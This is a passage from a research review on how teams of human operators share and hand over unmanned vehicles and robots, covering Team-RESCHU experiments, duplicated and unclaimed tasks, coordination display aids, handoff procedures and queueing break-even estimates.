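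In an operational queue, the platform signals when it needs help. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* describes experiments with the same control software in which robots reported their own faults, such as being stuck in a corner. Operators did better with these reports than without them. They did worse when the display showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole queue. All the faults took equally long to fix, so the order should not have mattered.

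In a follow-up experiment with four kinds of fault that took different times to repair, a display that put the quickest job first matched the open queue on several measures, including false identifications, and did better than a display in order of arrival. Operators who saw the whole queue missed more victims than those who saw one request at a time, perhaps because the list distracted them from the cameras. These experiments tested how an operator works through a queue and did not compare team structures. They suggest that the design of a shared pool's common display could matter as much as the decision to share, since each operator would see a longer list.

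More recent experiments use different tasks and technology. *Direct and Indirect Communication* (2021) compares ways for operators to communicate while they control a team of mobile robots. It lists poor cooperation, unbalanced workload and uneven awareness among the known difficulties of such teams. In *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues randomly paired 52 staff and students of the University of Sheffield and had each pair guide a simulated swarm to tasks scattered over an area. Every pair worked both with and without the ability to send robots to each other. Half of the pairs could communicate directly and the other half only indirectly.

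Sharing robots did not necessarily raise scores, but it significantly reduced the total distance the robots travelled. Pairs with direct communication completed more tasks than the others. Among the pairs without it, many of the highest scorers said they tried to anticipate what their partner would need.

Unlike in the Pittsburgh and MIT experiments, each operator in Sheffield led a separate group of robots and passed some of them over on request, so there was no common queue and it was always clear who controlled which robots. Sharing again brought little or no gain in the main score but improved another measure, which was distance travelled in Sheffield and reported workload at MIT. Miyauchi and colleagues also ran the system with small physical robots, and two operators completed five tasks in two and a half minutes. This showed that the arrangement works outside a simulator, but they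 did not run the same trial without sharing. Like the earlier studies, theirs tested only pairs of operators, and they name sharing among more than two as future work.

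## Three operators and nine vehicles: duplicated work and unclaimed tasks

The pairs in the 24-robot experiments did one kind of task, and in the MIT version they could agree aloud on who had which robot. The MIT group also studied teams of three operators who controlled different kinds of vehicle and coordinated by typed messages. The teams worked in Team-RESCHU, a search-and-rescue simulation that resembles a video game. It logged which operator sent which vehicle where, so the researchers could trace individual cases in which two operators took the same task or nobody did.

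### A contact that needs two vehicles

The team has nine vehicles, three for each operator. Unidentified objects, called contacts, appear on a map one after another. An operator has to send a scout vehicle to find out whether each contact is friendly or a threat. If it is friendly, a rescue vehicle then drops aid packages, and if it is a threat, a tactical vehicle destroys it. The second vehicle may set off before the scout has finished.

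Vehicles fly to their contacts by themselves, and the operator does a short task when one arrives. To identify a contact, the operator decides which of two objects appears in an overhead picture, which took 12.6 seconds on average in the first experiment. To destroy a threat, the operator centres jittery crosshairs on it, which took 13.9 seconds. A rescue took 34.7 seconds because aid packages fall slowly and drift in the wind.

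A contact here corresponds to a referral, and its total time in the system runs from its appearance until someone has aided or destroyed it. This includes the time before anyone sends a vehicle, the two flights, any wait for a busy operator and the tasks themselves. The researchers used the average of this time over all contacts in a session as the team's score.

The operators can see all the contacts but only their own vehicles. To see their teammates' vehicles, they must hold down a "Monitor Other Vehicles" button. Otherwise they depend on a chat window. If two operators send the same type of vehicle to a contact, only the first to start the task can complete it, and the other flight is wasted.

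The researchers compared two ways of dividing the vehicles. In a functional team, each operator runs all three vehicles of one type, so one operator does all the scouting, another all the rescues and a third all the attacks. In a divisional team, each operator has one vehicle of every type, so any operator may handle any contact at either stage.

A divisional team shares a pool of contacts, although each vehicle stays with one operator. A functional team is closer to sector assignment, because each operator has a separate queue that nobody else can serve. But the functional queues run in series, so a delay in scouting holds up the rescues and attacks. In a functional team, the type of task determines who does it, while a divisional team has to decide who will handle each contact.

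### Ten teams, with steady and bunched arrivals

Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, tested ten teams of three people with an average age of about 22. After about 40 minutes of training, each team completed four sessions of 16 contacts, one session for each combination of team structure and arrival pattern. The researchers set the workload to keep operators busy about half the time, because earlier work had found that performance was best below 70 percent utilisation.

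In the steady pattern, a new contact appeared every 30 seconds. In the bunched pattern, one contact appeared at the start and the other 15 clustered around 75 and 225 seconds into the session. All 16 arrived in a little over four minutes, compared with seven and a half in the steady pattern, so the bunched sessions were closer to a surge than to an ordinary workload with uneven arrivals.

Functional teams finished contacts faster overall, but they were significantly slower with bunched arrivals than with steady ones. The arrival pattern made no significant difference to divisional teams. Cummings and Mekdeci, who call the functional structure "mechanistic" and the divisional one "organic", conclude that the divisional structure copes better with an unpredictable environment because team members can share a burst of tasks.

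Two of the p-values reported for these results do not match their F values. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and a larger F gives a smaller p-value. For the difference between the structures, the 2009 paper reports F(1, 24) = 1.484 and p < 0.01, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.24. For the interaction, which is how much the effect of structure depends on the arrival pattern, it reports F(1, 24) = 10.47 and p = 0.04, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, a later book chapter by Gao, Cummings and Solovey on the same trials, reports the same numbers, so it does not help to correct them.

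Two misplaced decimal points would explain both mismatches, since an F of 14.84 and a p-value of 0.004 would each match the value reported with it, but this is a guess. The interaction is significant whether the F or the p-value is right, but the overall advantage of functional teams would not be significant if 1.484 were correct. The other tests in the 2009 paper are consistent, including the one for the slowdown of functional teams under bunched arrivals (t = 2.47, p = 0.03).

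The later chapter's summary also goes further than the 2009 paper by describing divisional teams as "performing better with erratic arrival". Cummings and Mekdeci found no significant difference between the structures in that condition. The evidence supports the claim that divisional teams lost little speed when contacts came in bunches, but not that they became faster than functional teams.

Queueing theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. An operator scouting alone gets a contact every 30 seconds and needs about 13 seconds to identify each one, so contacts rarely wait and a shared queue can save little time. Even if contacts arrive at random, by the standard formula, sharing a queue among three operators at 50 percent utilisation cuts the mean wait from one full handling time to about a sixth of one. For tasks that average about 18 seconds, this saves roughly 15 seconds per task,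 which a few messages about who should go can use up.

When contacts bunch together, seven or eight appear within about a minute and require more than 90 seconds of identification work. In a functional team, one person does all of it, while the other two have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Three divisional operators could share the work, spending about half a minute each.

### A simulation in which nobody collides

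Cummings and Mekdeci also simulated the teams. For divisional teams, the simulation gave each task to one randomly chosen free operator, or held it in a common queue if all three were busy. This excludes what they call task allocation errors, in which several operators or none attempt a task. This coordination required the simulated operators to send a message before they started each task.

The researchers at first simulated functional teams with no communication, since operators with fixed roles have nothing to negotiate. Under steady arrivals, the simulated teams were faster than the real ones. The transcripts showed that real functional teams had chatted and watched each other's vehicles. When the researchers added the time spent on this to the simulation, its results matched the measured averages in all four conditions, within the margin of error.

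The functional teams' lead therefore could not have come from an absence of coordination costs. Cummings and Mekdeci suggest that small differences in flight, reaction and handling times added up, although none was significant by itself. Specialisation may also have contributed, because a functional operator repeats one task while a divisional operator switches among three. In a separate experiment with several operators and independent robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that task specialisation correlated with performance.

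Simulations that assume a tidy division of tasks have also failed. In their paper on simulating operator pairs, Gao and Cummings describe a 2004 queueing model of a naval air defence team that did not predict the real team's performance. Its developers mostly blamed their assumptions about how the team divided tasks and their neglect of lost situation awareness.

### Two vehicles for one contact

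Gao and colleagues reexamined the ten teams' records to find out why the divisional teams had been slow. They counted an assignment conflict when two vehicles were heading for the same contact, and an engagement conflict when two operators tried to carry out the task at the same contact.

| Average per session | Divisional teams | Functional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment conflicts | 16.65 | 9.75 |
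| Engagement conflicts | 3.40 | 0 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.027 and p < 0.001). The 16 contacts need a total of 32 flights, so a divisional team had about one assignment conflict for every two required flights.

The number for functional teams is puzzling, because only one operator in each team has scouts and no colleague could have sent a second one. Some of these conflicts may be an operator's own duplicates, or cases where a rescue and a tactical vehicle both set off before the scout had reported. Some of the divisional teams' conflicts may be harmless for the same reasons. The standard deviation across functional sessions (11.36) was also larger than the average, so a few sessions probably account for many of the conflicts.

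Engagement conflicts are a cleaner measure of confusion over ownership. Functional teams had zero by design, because no two operators in the simulation had the same type of vehicle. Divisional teams averaged 3.40, so about three times per session two operators had both flown to a contact and were both trying to do the job.

Conflicts that the team did resolve also took time. In one exchange, the operators with the call signs Bravo and Alpha each announced that they were taking contact 1. Charlie, the third operator, wrote that Bravo was closer and that Alpha should take contact 2, and Alpha confirmed. Settling who should go to contact 1 took four typed messages. The team had no appointed leader, and Charlie assumed the role.

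### The contact nobody took

A divisional team can also leave a contact without a vehicle while several vehicles are idle. Gao and colleagues reconstruct one such period from a session with steady arrivals.

Alpha had sent a scout to contact 4 and later committed its other two vehicles, one to a threat (contact 0) and one to a friendly contact (contact 3). Alpha reported some of these moves in the chat. Bravo was attacking a threat at contact 2 and told Alpha to take contact 0. Bravo then claimed contact 4 once it had turned out to be a threat, and later sent a vehicle to contact 7. Only one of Bravo's vehicles was busy at any time.

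Charlie had just finished identifying contact 3 and was looking for work. Charlie sent vehicles to contact 4 while it was still unidentified, to contact 3 after it was identified as friendly, to contact 4 again after it was identified as a threat, and to contact 0. Alpha or Bravo had already claimed each one. Charlie then asked in the chat who had taken one of the contacts, and sent a vehicle to contact 1.

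Five of the nine vehicles were idle during this time, two of Bravo's and all three of Charlie's. Nobody had sent a vehicle to contact 5, which needed only a scout, and Charlie's scout had just become free. Bravo also had a scout, but it may have been the vehicle sent to contact 7.

Alpha and Bravo had used the chat much as they should, so more announcements might not have helped. Claimed and unclaimed contacts looked the same on the map, so Charlie had to read the claims in the chat, remember them and match their numbers to the map icons while also running a scouting task.

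The researchers chose this stretch as an example because it contained the longest idle time in the session. Across all the sessions, teams that sent more messages left contacts waiting for a vehicle for less time (r = −0.427), and teams with shorter waits finished contacts sooner (r = 0.392). The number of messages did not correlate significantly with completion time. Gao and colleagues infer that talking helped indirectly by shortening the time before someone acted.

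Both correlations are moderate, and each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The published p-values are consistent with a test that treats the 40 sessions as independent, but only ten teams produced those sessions, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. More capable teams may also have had more time to type.

### What each operator believes about the others

Gao and Cummings (2014), in *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork*, propose a model of how such failures arise. Each operator has beliefs about every operator's vehicles, including their own, and decides whether to go to a contact based on those beliefs. The model arranges the beliefs in a matrix, with a row for each operator who holds them and a column for each operator whose vehicles they describe.

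The entry in row i and column j combines two beliefs that operator i has about operator j, namely how far j's vehicles are from the contact and whether they are free. A free vehicle counts at its actual distance, and a busy one counts as infinitely far away. Only vehicles of the type that the contact needs are considered, and if j has several, the nearest free one counts:

kᵢⱼ = min (aᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ), where a = 1 for a free vehicle and ∞ for a busy one, and d is the distance

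Operator i goes to the contact if kᵢᵢ is smaller than every other entry in row i, that is, if i believes their own vehicle is the closest available. When all the rows are correct, they are identical, so exactly one operator goes unless two vehicles are equally close or all are busy.

Suppose a contact needs a scout, and Alpha's scout is 4 kilometres away, Bravo's 6 and Charlie's 9. The table shows two situations in which only one of nine beliefs is wrong.

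| Situation | Operator | Belief about Alpha | Belief about Bravo | Belief about Charlie | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scouts are free | Alpha | 4 | 6 | 9 | Goes |
| | Bravo | ∞ (wrong) | 6 | 9 | Goes |
| | Charlie | 4 | 6 | 9 | Stays |
| Alpha's scout is busy | Alpha | ∞ | 6 | 9 | Stays |
| | Bravo | 4 (wrong) | 6 | 9 | Stays |
| | Charlie | ∞ | 6 | 9 | Stays |

In the first situation, Bravo thinks Alpha is busy, and two scouts fly to the same contact. In the second, Bravo thinks Alpha is free and will go. Charlie correctly sees that Bravo is the nearest free operator and leaves the contact to Bravo. Nobody goes, although two scouts are free and each operator has followed the rule.

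Communication corrects the matrix in two ways. An operator who announces a plan updates the column about themselves in the row of each teammate who reads the message. An operator who asks a question, or holds down the button that shows the other vehicles, updates their own row. Gao and Cummings point out that each of these steps can fail because people may not announce what they do, and teammates may notice a message late or ignore it.

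The matrix records whether a vehicle is busy but not which contact it is busy with, an omission that matters in the example of contact 5. If Charlie had known only that Alpha's scout was busy, the rule could have sent Charlie's scout to contact 4 as well. Gao and Cummings leave such clashes for the operators to resolve by talking in a later step, but by then the second vehicle may already be on its way. They present the model as conceptual and leave quantifying it and linking it to performance to future work.

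### Showing which contacts have an owner

Cummings and Mekdeci had suggested that a leader or a decision aid might lower the coordination cost of divisional teams. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested two simple aids that showed whether a contact had a vehicle. The first turned a contact's icon white and shrank it as soon as someone assigned the contact a vehicle. The second listed the contacts that had no vehicle yet, sorted by type, and operators could hide the list.

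The experiment recruited 81 people in teams of three and lost three teams to system errors, leaving 24 teams of students, all divisional. Half the teams had steady arrivals and half had bunched ones. The participants sat in one room but could not see each other's screens. After training and a practice session, each team had five minutes to discuss strategy. It then completed four sessions in varying order, one each with no aid, the icons, the list and both aids.

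| Average | No aid | Icons | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a contact (seconds) | 292 | 277 | 262 | 242 |
| Vehicle travel time (seconds) | 47.8 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Time spent viewing teammates' vehicles (seconds) | 261 | 232 | 225 | 206 |
| Chat messages per session | 13.75 | 5.79 | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams completed a contact 50 seconds (17 percent) sooner than with neither. This effect was narrowly significant (p = 0.007 against a threshold of 0.008, which the researchers had lowered because they were testing several measures). The effect on workload was also significant but small, at about 4 points on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by 12.

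The number of messages fell by about 60 percent with either aid. Gao and colleagues found the largest drop in messages about what the sender was doing or about to do. Without an aid, teams averaged fewer than 14 messages in a session with 16 contacts and at least 32 flights, so they must have left many claims unannounced. Both aids published every claim without any typing.

Both kinds of conflict varied significantly with the display (p < 0.001 for assignments and p = 0.004 for engagements). Teams had the fewest conflicts when they had the icons, with or without the list. The list alone was little better than no aid. Bunched arrivals caused more conflicts than steady ones, which suggests that a divisional team has the most conflicts in the conditions where its flexibility is most useful.

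But the icons, which did most to prevent duplication, saved only 15 seconds per contact, while the list saved 30. Duplicated work therefore cannot be the whole reason for the slow completion times. A white icon shows an operator who is about to send a vehicle that somebody else has the contact. The list shows which contacts are still unclaimed, and participants said it was most useful for noticing new contacts and checking for forgotten ones. It would have helped Charlie find contact 5.

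The measurements only partly support this explanation. If the list worked by exposing neglected contacts, the time before someone assigned a vehicle should have fallen, but it did not change significantly. The list shortened flights, perhaps because operators who could see all the open contacts chose nearer ones. With both aids, the overall saving was 50 seconds, but travel time fell by only 8 seconds, or 16 if the figure counts each of a contact's two flights separately. The rest of the saving must come from stages where no single difference was large enough to detect.

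Participants ranked the icons above the list, although they were faster with the list. They complained that the list covered part of the map and that matching numbers to icons took effort, and teams hid it 20 percent of the time on average. Those who hid it more also spent longer looking up their teammates' vehicles (r = 0.38). A white icon, however, no longer showed whether the contact was friendly or a threat.

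The second experiment did not include functional teams, so it cannot show whether a divisional team with these aids would perform as well as a functional one. Completion times from the two experiments are not comparable, because the second used smaller screens and its individual tasks took much longer. A rescue, for example, took 52.9 seconds instead of 34.7. Gao and colleagues conclude that shared information can preserve the flexibility of divisional teams while limiting their coordination costs. Their data support the claim about coordination costs better than the claim about flexibility, because the effect of the aids did not depend significantly on the arrival pattern.

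Practice may matter about as much as the display. Teams that reported more experience with team video games finished contacts sooner (r = −0.417) and rated their workload lower (r = −0.494), while experience with shooting, strategy or visual search games made no significant difference. Players of team games may have learned habits for claiming tasks and watching what others take.

More shared information does not always help. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolstad and Endsley (2000) in which an abstracted display of teammates' information improved performance, while a complete copy of their screens lowered it and raised workload. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, by Frost, Ruff and Behymer, describes a later tool for teams that control unmanned vehicles. Like an extended version of the list, it summarised the priority, assignment and completion status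 of each task for the whole team. Their evaluation found that critical task details still needed to be easier to reach.

Duplicated work seems easier to prevent with referrals than it was in Team-RESCHU, because reviewing an image does not require a flight and software can lock each image for the first operator who opens it. The lock would not help with a referral that every operator has seen and left for someone else, so a shared queue would also have to show how long each unopened case has been waiting.

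### Talking less and helping less

Two studies of command-and-control teams bear on how much a shared pool should encourage operators to talk and help each other. *Communication Overhead* (2004), by MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty, describes six-person military teams that performed better when they talked less. Gao and colleagues also credit it with finding that functional teams do better when tasks and surroundings are predictable, and divisional teams when tasks and surroundings are uncertain. Team-RESCHU, which used three-person teams, reproduced part of this pattern. Its functional teams did better with steady arrivals, but its divisional teams did not clearly do better with bunched ones.

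The finding about communication seems to contradict the first Team-RESCHU experiment, in which contacts waited less in teams that sent more messages. The second experiment helps to reconcile the two. When the display showed who had claimed what, the same teams sent far fewer messages and worked faster. Messages shorten the wait when they are the only way to learn about a claim, but they become a burden when the team's structure or display already provides that information. A low message rate could therefore mean either that a team is well organised or that its members have lost track of each other.

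*Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) reports a compatible result for management teams. The amount, content and means of their communication predicted both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were, but only coordination predicted success. On Serfaty's podcast MINDWORKS, the researcher Nancy Cooke explains that good teams talked less than poor ones because their members knew each other's roles and mentioned only what was important.

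That kind of economy may take time to develop. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* reports research by Marlow and colleagues in which better communication improved performance in teams that met face to face or already knew each other. The researchers did not find this effect in virtual or unfamiliar teams, which would include operators who cover for each other from different sites or first meet during a surge. Marlow et al. (2018) also note that studies define and measure communication in many ways, so a count of chat messages may not agree with a measure of how openly a team shares information.

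Barnes and colleagues (2008) found that backup behaviour, in which team members help each other with their tasks, can do harm when helpers neglect their own work, especially when the workload is evenly spread, according to the summary in Gao and colleagues' study of pairs. If everyone has about the same amount to do, the helper has no more spare time than the person being helped, and the time spent noticing the need, asking and taking over comes out of the helper's own work. When one person has far more to do than the others, the benefit of helping can outweigh this lost time.

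In the teams that Barnes and colleagues describe, helpers have their own tasks, which they may neglect while helping others. In a divisional team, nobody owns a contact until they claim it, so a helper may neglect a task that no operator regards as theirs. Contact 5 waited while Charlie sent vehicles to four tasks that already had an owner. Contacts were arriving every 30 seconds in that session, and neither Alpha nor Bravo had asked for help.

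## Handing a vehicle or a case from one operator to another

In Team-RESCHU, each vehicle stayed with one operator for the whole session, so nobody had to take over a colleague's vehicle. A shared pool creates such takeovers constantly. A drone may send a second referral about the same roadside shape when a different operator is free, or an operator with two urgent cases may give one of the drones to a neighbour. A whole shift also hands over its drones when it goes off duty.

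### The four steps

A handoff starts when one operator decides to release a vehicle or case. That operator then passes on the context by voice, in notes or through a shared screen, and the receiving operator uses it to rebuild situation awareness. Finally, both confirm who has control. Each step takes operators' time and has its own typical errors.

*Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Wolter and Davikoff, describes how 13 experts would hand a drone from one remote pilot to another. NASA brought together pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher to discuss 25 scenarios in which a few remote pilots supervise many large cargo drones, an arrangement it calls m:N operations (m pilots, N aircraft). Only two scenarios were about handoffs, but the subject came up in nearly all 25. The results are expert opinion about a future system, and nobody timed a handoff.

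Handing over an aircraft adds work when a pilot is already busiest, so an overloaded pilot may do it too late. The experts suggested that dispatchers could warn pilots of bad weather or a runway closure early enough for them to reduce their workload beforehand. In most scenarios the pilots preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over a routine one, because a routine flight is quicker to explain. They made an exception for busy airspace, where a normal flight approaching a large airport may be harder to hand over than a faulty one cruising far from other traffic.

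The context to hand over with an aircraft includes its position, altitude and speed, any faults, the traffic nearby, and the clearances it has received or expects. The usual error is to leave out some of this information, and the receiver may not know what to ask. Clark, Stanton and Revell's study of spoken handovers between two drivers, *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, describes the handover as a weak point because situation awareness drops and communication may break down.

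The receiving operator has to rebuild situation awareness and may act on an incomplete picture if time is short. For planned handoffs, the NASA experts wanted the receiving pilot to watch the flight "over-the-shoulder" before taking control. Some also proposed that the outgoing pilot keep watching for a while after the handoff, but this had less support because it occupies two people with one aircraft.

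This rebuilding depends partly on how an organisation divides the work. The NASA researchers assumed that each pilot would cover one area and one phase of flight, such as cruise or approach. The pilot would already know the weather, routes and traffic there, but would regularly receive unfamiliar aircraft in mid-flight. A pilot who stays with an aircraft from take-off to landing knows its history but has to learn each new area. A command post must similarly choose between operators who know a sector and operators who know a platform.

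If the operators skip the confirmation, both may believe they have control, or neither may. These are the two belief errors in Gao and Cummings's matrix. A missed handoff played a part in the 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters. The usual safeguard is for the receiver to repeat the instruction back. Saephan and Sadler timed exchanges of this kind in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025). Twelve licensed pilots each supervised four or twelve simulated air taxis and called a controller whenever a taxi entered or left a controlled zone.

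With four aircraft, asking to cross a zone, hearing the answer and repeating it back took an average of 17.0 seconds. Reporting that an aircraft had left a zone, which needed only an acknowledgement, took 9.6 seconds. In 27 of the 1,117 exchanges the pilot did not repeat the answer back, and in two the controller never responded. Wrong call signs and wrong frequencies were also common. These calls were between pilots and controllers, not operators handing over a vehicle, but they give an idea of how long a spoken confirmation takes and how it fails.

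Confirming who has the controls may still leave it unclear who is responsible. The NASA experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other, so Wolter and Davikoff's results cover only physical control.

### Borrowing robots in a swarm

The Sheffield experiment with simulated swarms measured the effects of operators lending each other platforms on request. Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023), in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, distinguish this arrangement from both sector assignment and a shared pool. They warn that a shared pool may cause "diffusion of responsibility", similar to the loafing of the Shanghai cashiers, but they take this point from the Pittsburgh group's work and did not measure it themselves.

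Each operator drove a leader robot followed by a share of 20 worker robots. Each task needed 1 to 12 workers to stay at the site for 5 to 30 seconds. An operator who was short of workers could ask the partner for more, and the partner decided how many to send. Some workers left their teams to form a chain between the two leaders, and the borrowed workers travelled along it. In the comparison condition, operators could not exchange workers, but they could bring both teams to the same task.

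Pairs of operators made an average of 24 transfers in a ten-minute trial, more than one for every worker in the swarm. They scored about 97 points with sharing and 103 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.112). They rated their workload slightly higher with sharing, at 3.59 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

The borrowed workers spent little time travelling. The teams were an average of 1.45 metres apart and the robots could travel 8 centimetres a second, so a transfer took about 18 seconds at full speed. At that rate, 24 transfers took under 4 percent of the workers' total time. But a team of ten that waits for two more workers is idle for those 18 seconds, which wastes five times as much robot time as the journey. Miyauchi and colleagues point out that teams able to share workers spread further apart,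 which left fewer workers in each team. The best scorers chose tasks that needed no more workers than they already had, so they seldom had to wait.

An operator's equivalent of the journey is the time between asking for a drone and being able to use it. If a convoy is waiting for the answer, a slow transfer mainly hurts the convoy.

### Experienced crews sharing drones

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports several small studies with experienced Israeli military drone operators. In one, operators watched a building, reported every vehicle that entered or left, and tracked suspicious ones. Six operators did this with two drones, either alone or in pairs, and eight did it with three drones, either alone or in teams of three. Some of the operators working alone had a toolkit that could, for example, make one drone's camera follow another's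 or move a camera automatically through a list of points.

| Drones and crew | Vehicles reported more than once | Time until the mission stabilised | Missed entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones, two operators | 15% | 10 min | 3% |
| Two drones, one operator | 5% | 6 min | 4% |
| Two drones, one operator with toolkit | 5% | 2 min | 3% |
| Three drones, three operators | 25% | 13 min | 1% |
| Three drones, one operator with toolkit | 8% | 3.5 min | 3% |

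With two drones, the pair missed about as many vehicles as the single operator but took four minutes longer to settle into the task and made three times as many duplicate reports. With three drones, the team performed significantly better overall (p < 0.01) but again made more duplicate reports and took longer to settle. Teams of four talked incessantly and made numerous duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues conclude that a single operator does better when tasks are similar or areas overlap, and that a team does better otherwise.

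The three-drone comparison is uneven because only the single operator had the toolkit. The two-drone crews without it give the fairest measure of the time that working together adds. But the four minutes cover everything the pair had to settle at the start, such as who would watch which entrance, so they don't measure how long a single takeover takes.

In a second study by the same group, a ground robot patrolled a border fence at 7 kilometres an hour. With one person driving and another watching, crews identified hazards on the fence in 3 seconds and missed 2 percent of them. Operators who did both jobs alone took 9 seconds and missed 5 percent. But in the two-person crews, the observer had to tell the driver about a hazard before the driver could stop, and the crews were often slow to stop. The robot travelled about two metres for every second of that delay.

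### Transfer by request and approval

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, by Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment by NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli researchers in which pairs could pass simulated drones between two networked stations. The participants were six pairs of friends or co-workers, all young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military or flying experience. One partner watched a building in a city and the other a suburban road, and they shared three or five drones.

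Both partners could see the video from every drone, but only one could control each drone at a time. To take over a drone, an operator pressed a request button, the partner approved, and control passed immediately. The researchers told the pairs to release a drone if the other person needed it for a more important task. The top priority was to fire on vehicles that suddenly displayed a gun, and an operator had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera before firing. With three drones between two people, at least one partner had to borrow a drone to fire.

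This procedure handles release and confirmation in software and prevents two people from steering the same drone. The shared video also lets the receiver start building situation awareness before the transfer. Fern and colleagues conclude that the pairs successfully moved drones to whoever had the most pressing task. The experiment shows that the procedure is workable, but they do not report how many transfers took place or how long they took, and they did not test pairs who were unable to share.

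*Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams* (Oldham, Ruff and colleagues, 2024) describes three displays for teams in different places that share unmanned vehicles, and assesses their usability. One is a panel for transfer requests, and another shows the status of each vehicle. The research team includes Frost, Ruff and Behymer, who built the task display for unmanned-vehicle teams described earlier.

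### Do handoff aids help?

Fern and colleagues tested two kinds of aid against fully manual control. The "tools", meant to make it easier to switch between drones, showed where each camera was pointing and which drones would have a good view of a chosen spot, kept a camera's coverage constant as the drone moved, and linked cameras. The "plays" were commands that set up the flight path and camera for a whole task, such as watching a road.

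| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Armed vehicles dealt with correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to deal with an armed vehicle, city area | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

The tools halved the time that operators needed in the city, but the operators dealt correctly with far fewer armed vehicles. The time saving may be misleading, because time could be measured only for vehicles that the operators engaged, and with the tools these may have been the easier ones. The plays saved as much time without this loss. Fern and colleagues suspect that participants had not worked out when each tool would be useful, whereas each play matched a task. Participants also answered fewer chat messages with either aid, which Fern and colleagues see as a sign of tunnel vision.

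Participants rated the tools' usefulness 6.75 out of 7 on average, the same as they rated the plays, so good ratings are weak evidence that a handoff aid works. Operators' experience may matter more. Porat and colleagues call the display of alternative camera views probably the most successful of the tools they designed for switching drones within a team, but they worked with experienced operators, who would know when to look for a better angle.

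Making transfers easier can also make them more frequent. Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues' *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* compared manual handoffs with a tool that let operators select and group the vehicles to pass on. Operators handed off vehicles more often when more things went wrong and when they had the tool. They also felt that they could take longer to resolve a problem. That helps an operator who was rushing, but if a tool halves the time for each handoff and triples the number, the team spends 50% more time on handoffs.

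None of these aids summarises a case for the next operator. The nearest proposals come from the NASA experts, who wanted software to fill in the handoff checklist and pilots to keep running notes on important events. The pilots insisted that the receiver still verify every item, although they expected this to take less effort than typing it in. An automatic summary of a referral may also save little time if the operator checks it against the footage, but without that check, any mistake in it passes to the next person. A fair test would measure both the time until the receiver can act and the errors passed on.

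### Returning to one's own platform and taking over another's

An operator who looks after several platforms has to regain situation awareness each time they switch from one to another. Sector assignment does not remove this problem, which can be severe. When Porat and colleagues gave ten experienced operators three drones each, to guard a building, track a vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven gave up before the end. Each was solely responsible for all three drones, and the difficulty was following three videos at once.

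The extra work from sharing is only the difference between taking over a colleague's vehicle and returning to one's own. The MIT experiment with 24 robots suggests that this difference can be small, because pool and sector operators handled victims about equally fast. But the robots chose their own routes, so even sector operators had to work out where a robot was each time. The difference is likely to be larger when operators plan routes themselves or follow a suspect for an hour, because they then know things that the screen does not show.

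The average extra handling time from sharing, as a fraction of the normal handling time, is

overhead = f × (t − s) / τ

Here t is the time an operator takes to get oriented on another person's platform, s the time to return to their own, and τ the mean handling time. The factor f is the share of cases that go to someone other than the operator who last handled the platform. If any free operator takes the next case, f is about a half with two operators, three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten. The time lost to handovers per case therefore levels off as the pool grows, while the number of pairs who may need to talk keeps rising.

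### A measured delay against the break-even values

Wang and colleagues' study gives a rough value for t − s. Their pairs needed 18.6 seconds per victim with manual waypoints and 31.4 seconds with automated navigation, a difference of 12.8 seconds, or 69 percent of the shorter time. This difference can serve as an estimate of the extra time needed to take over a colleague's platform, although software had planned the routes in the study. The estimate may be too high because robots under manual control often stood still, which makes marking easier.

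The table compares this delay with the break-even values for two operators. It shows the highest utilisation at which a shared queue still gives faster answers than separate queues, if the delay stays at 12.8 seconds regardless of case length.

| Mean handling time | Overhead if every case changes operator | Sharing pays up to | Overhead if half of them do | Sharing pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
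| 18.6 seconds | 69% | never | 34% | never |
| 1 minute | 21% | 57% utilisation | 11% | 79% utilisation |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 92% utilisation | 2% | 96% utilisation |

A pool of two operators with one-minute referrals would therefore lose its whole advantage at about 80 percent utilisation. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which operators of several drones performed worse when they were busy for less than 40 percent or more than 70 percent of the time. As utilisation rises from 40 to 70 percent, the break-even overhead falls from 25 to about 15 percent, so the pool would keep some advantage with the 11 percent overhead in the table.

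A spoken confirmation at each change of operator would use up the margin. A 9.6-second exchange occupies two people, so it takes about 19 seconds of staff time. Adding the 12.8 seconds brings each takeover to 32 seconds, which averages 27 percent of a one-minute case when half of the cases change operator. With two operators, pooling would then not be worthwhile at any utilisation. A command post that pools short referrals should therefore let the software record who has each case, and keep speech for cases with a complicated history.

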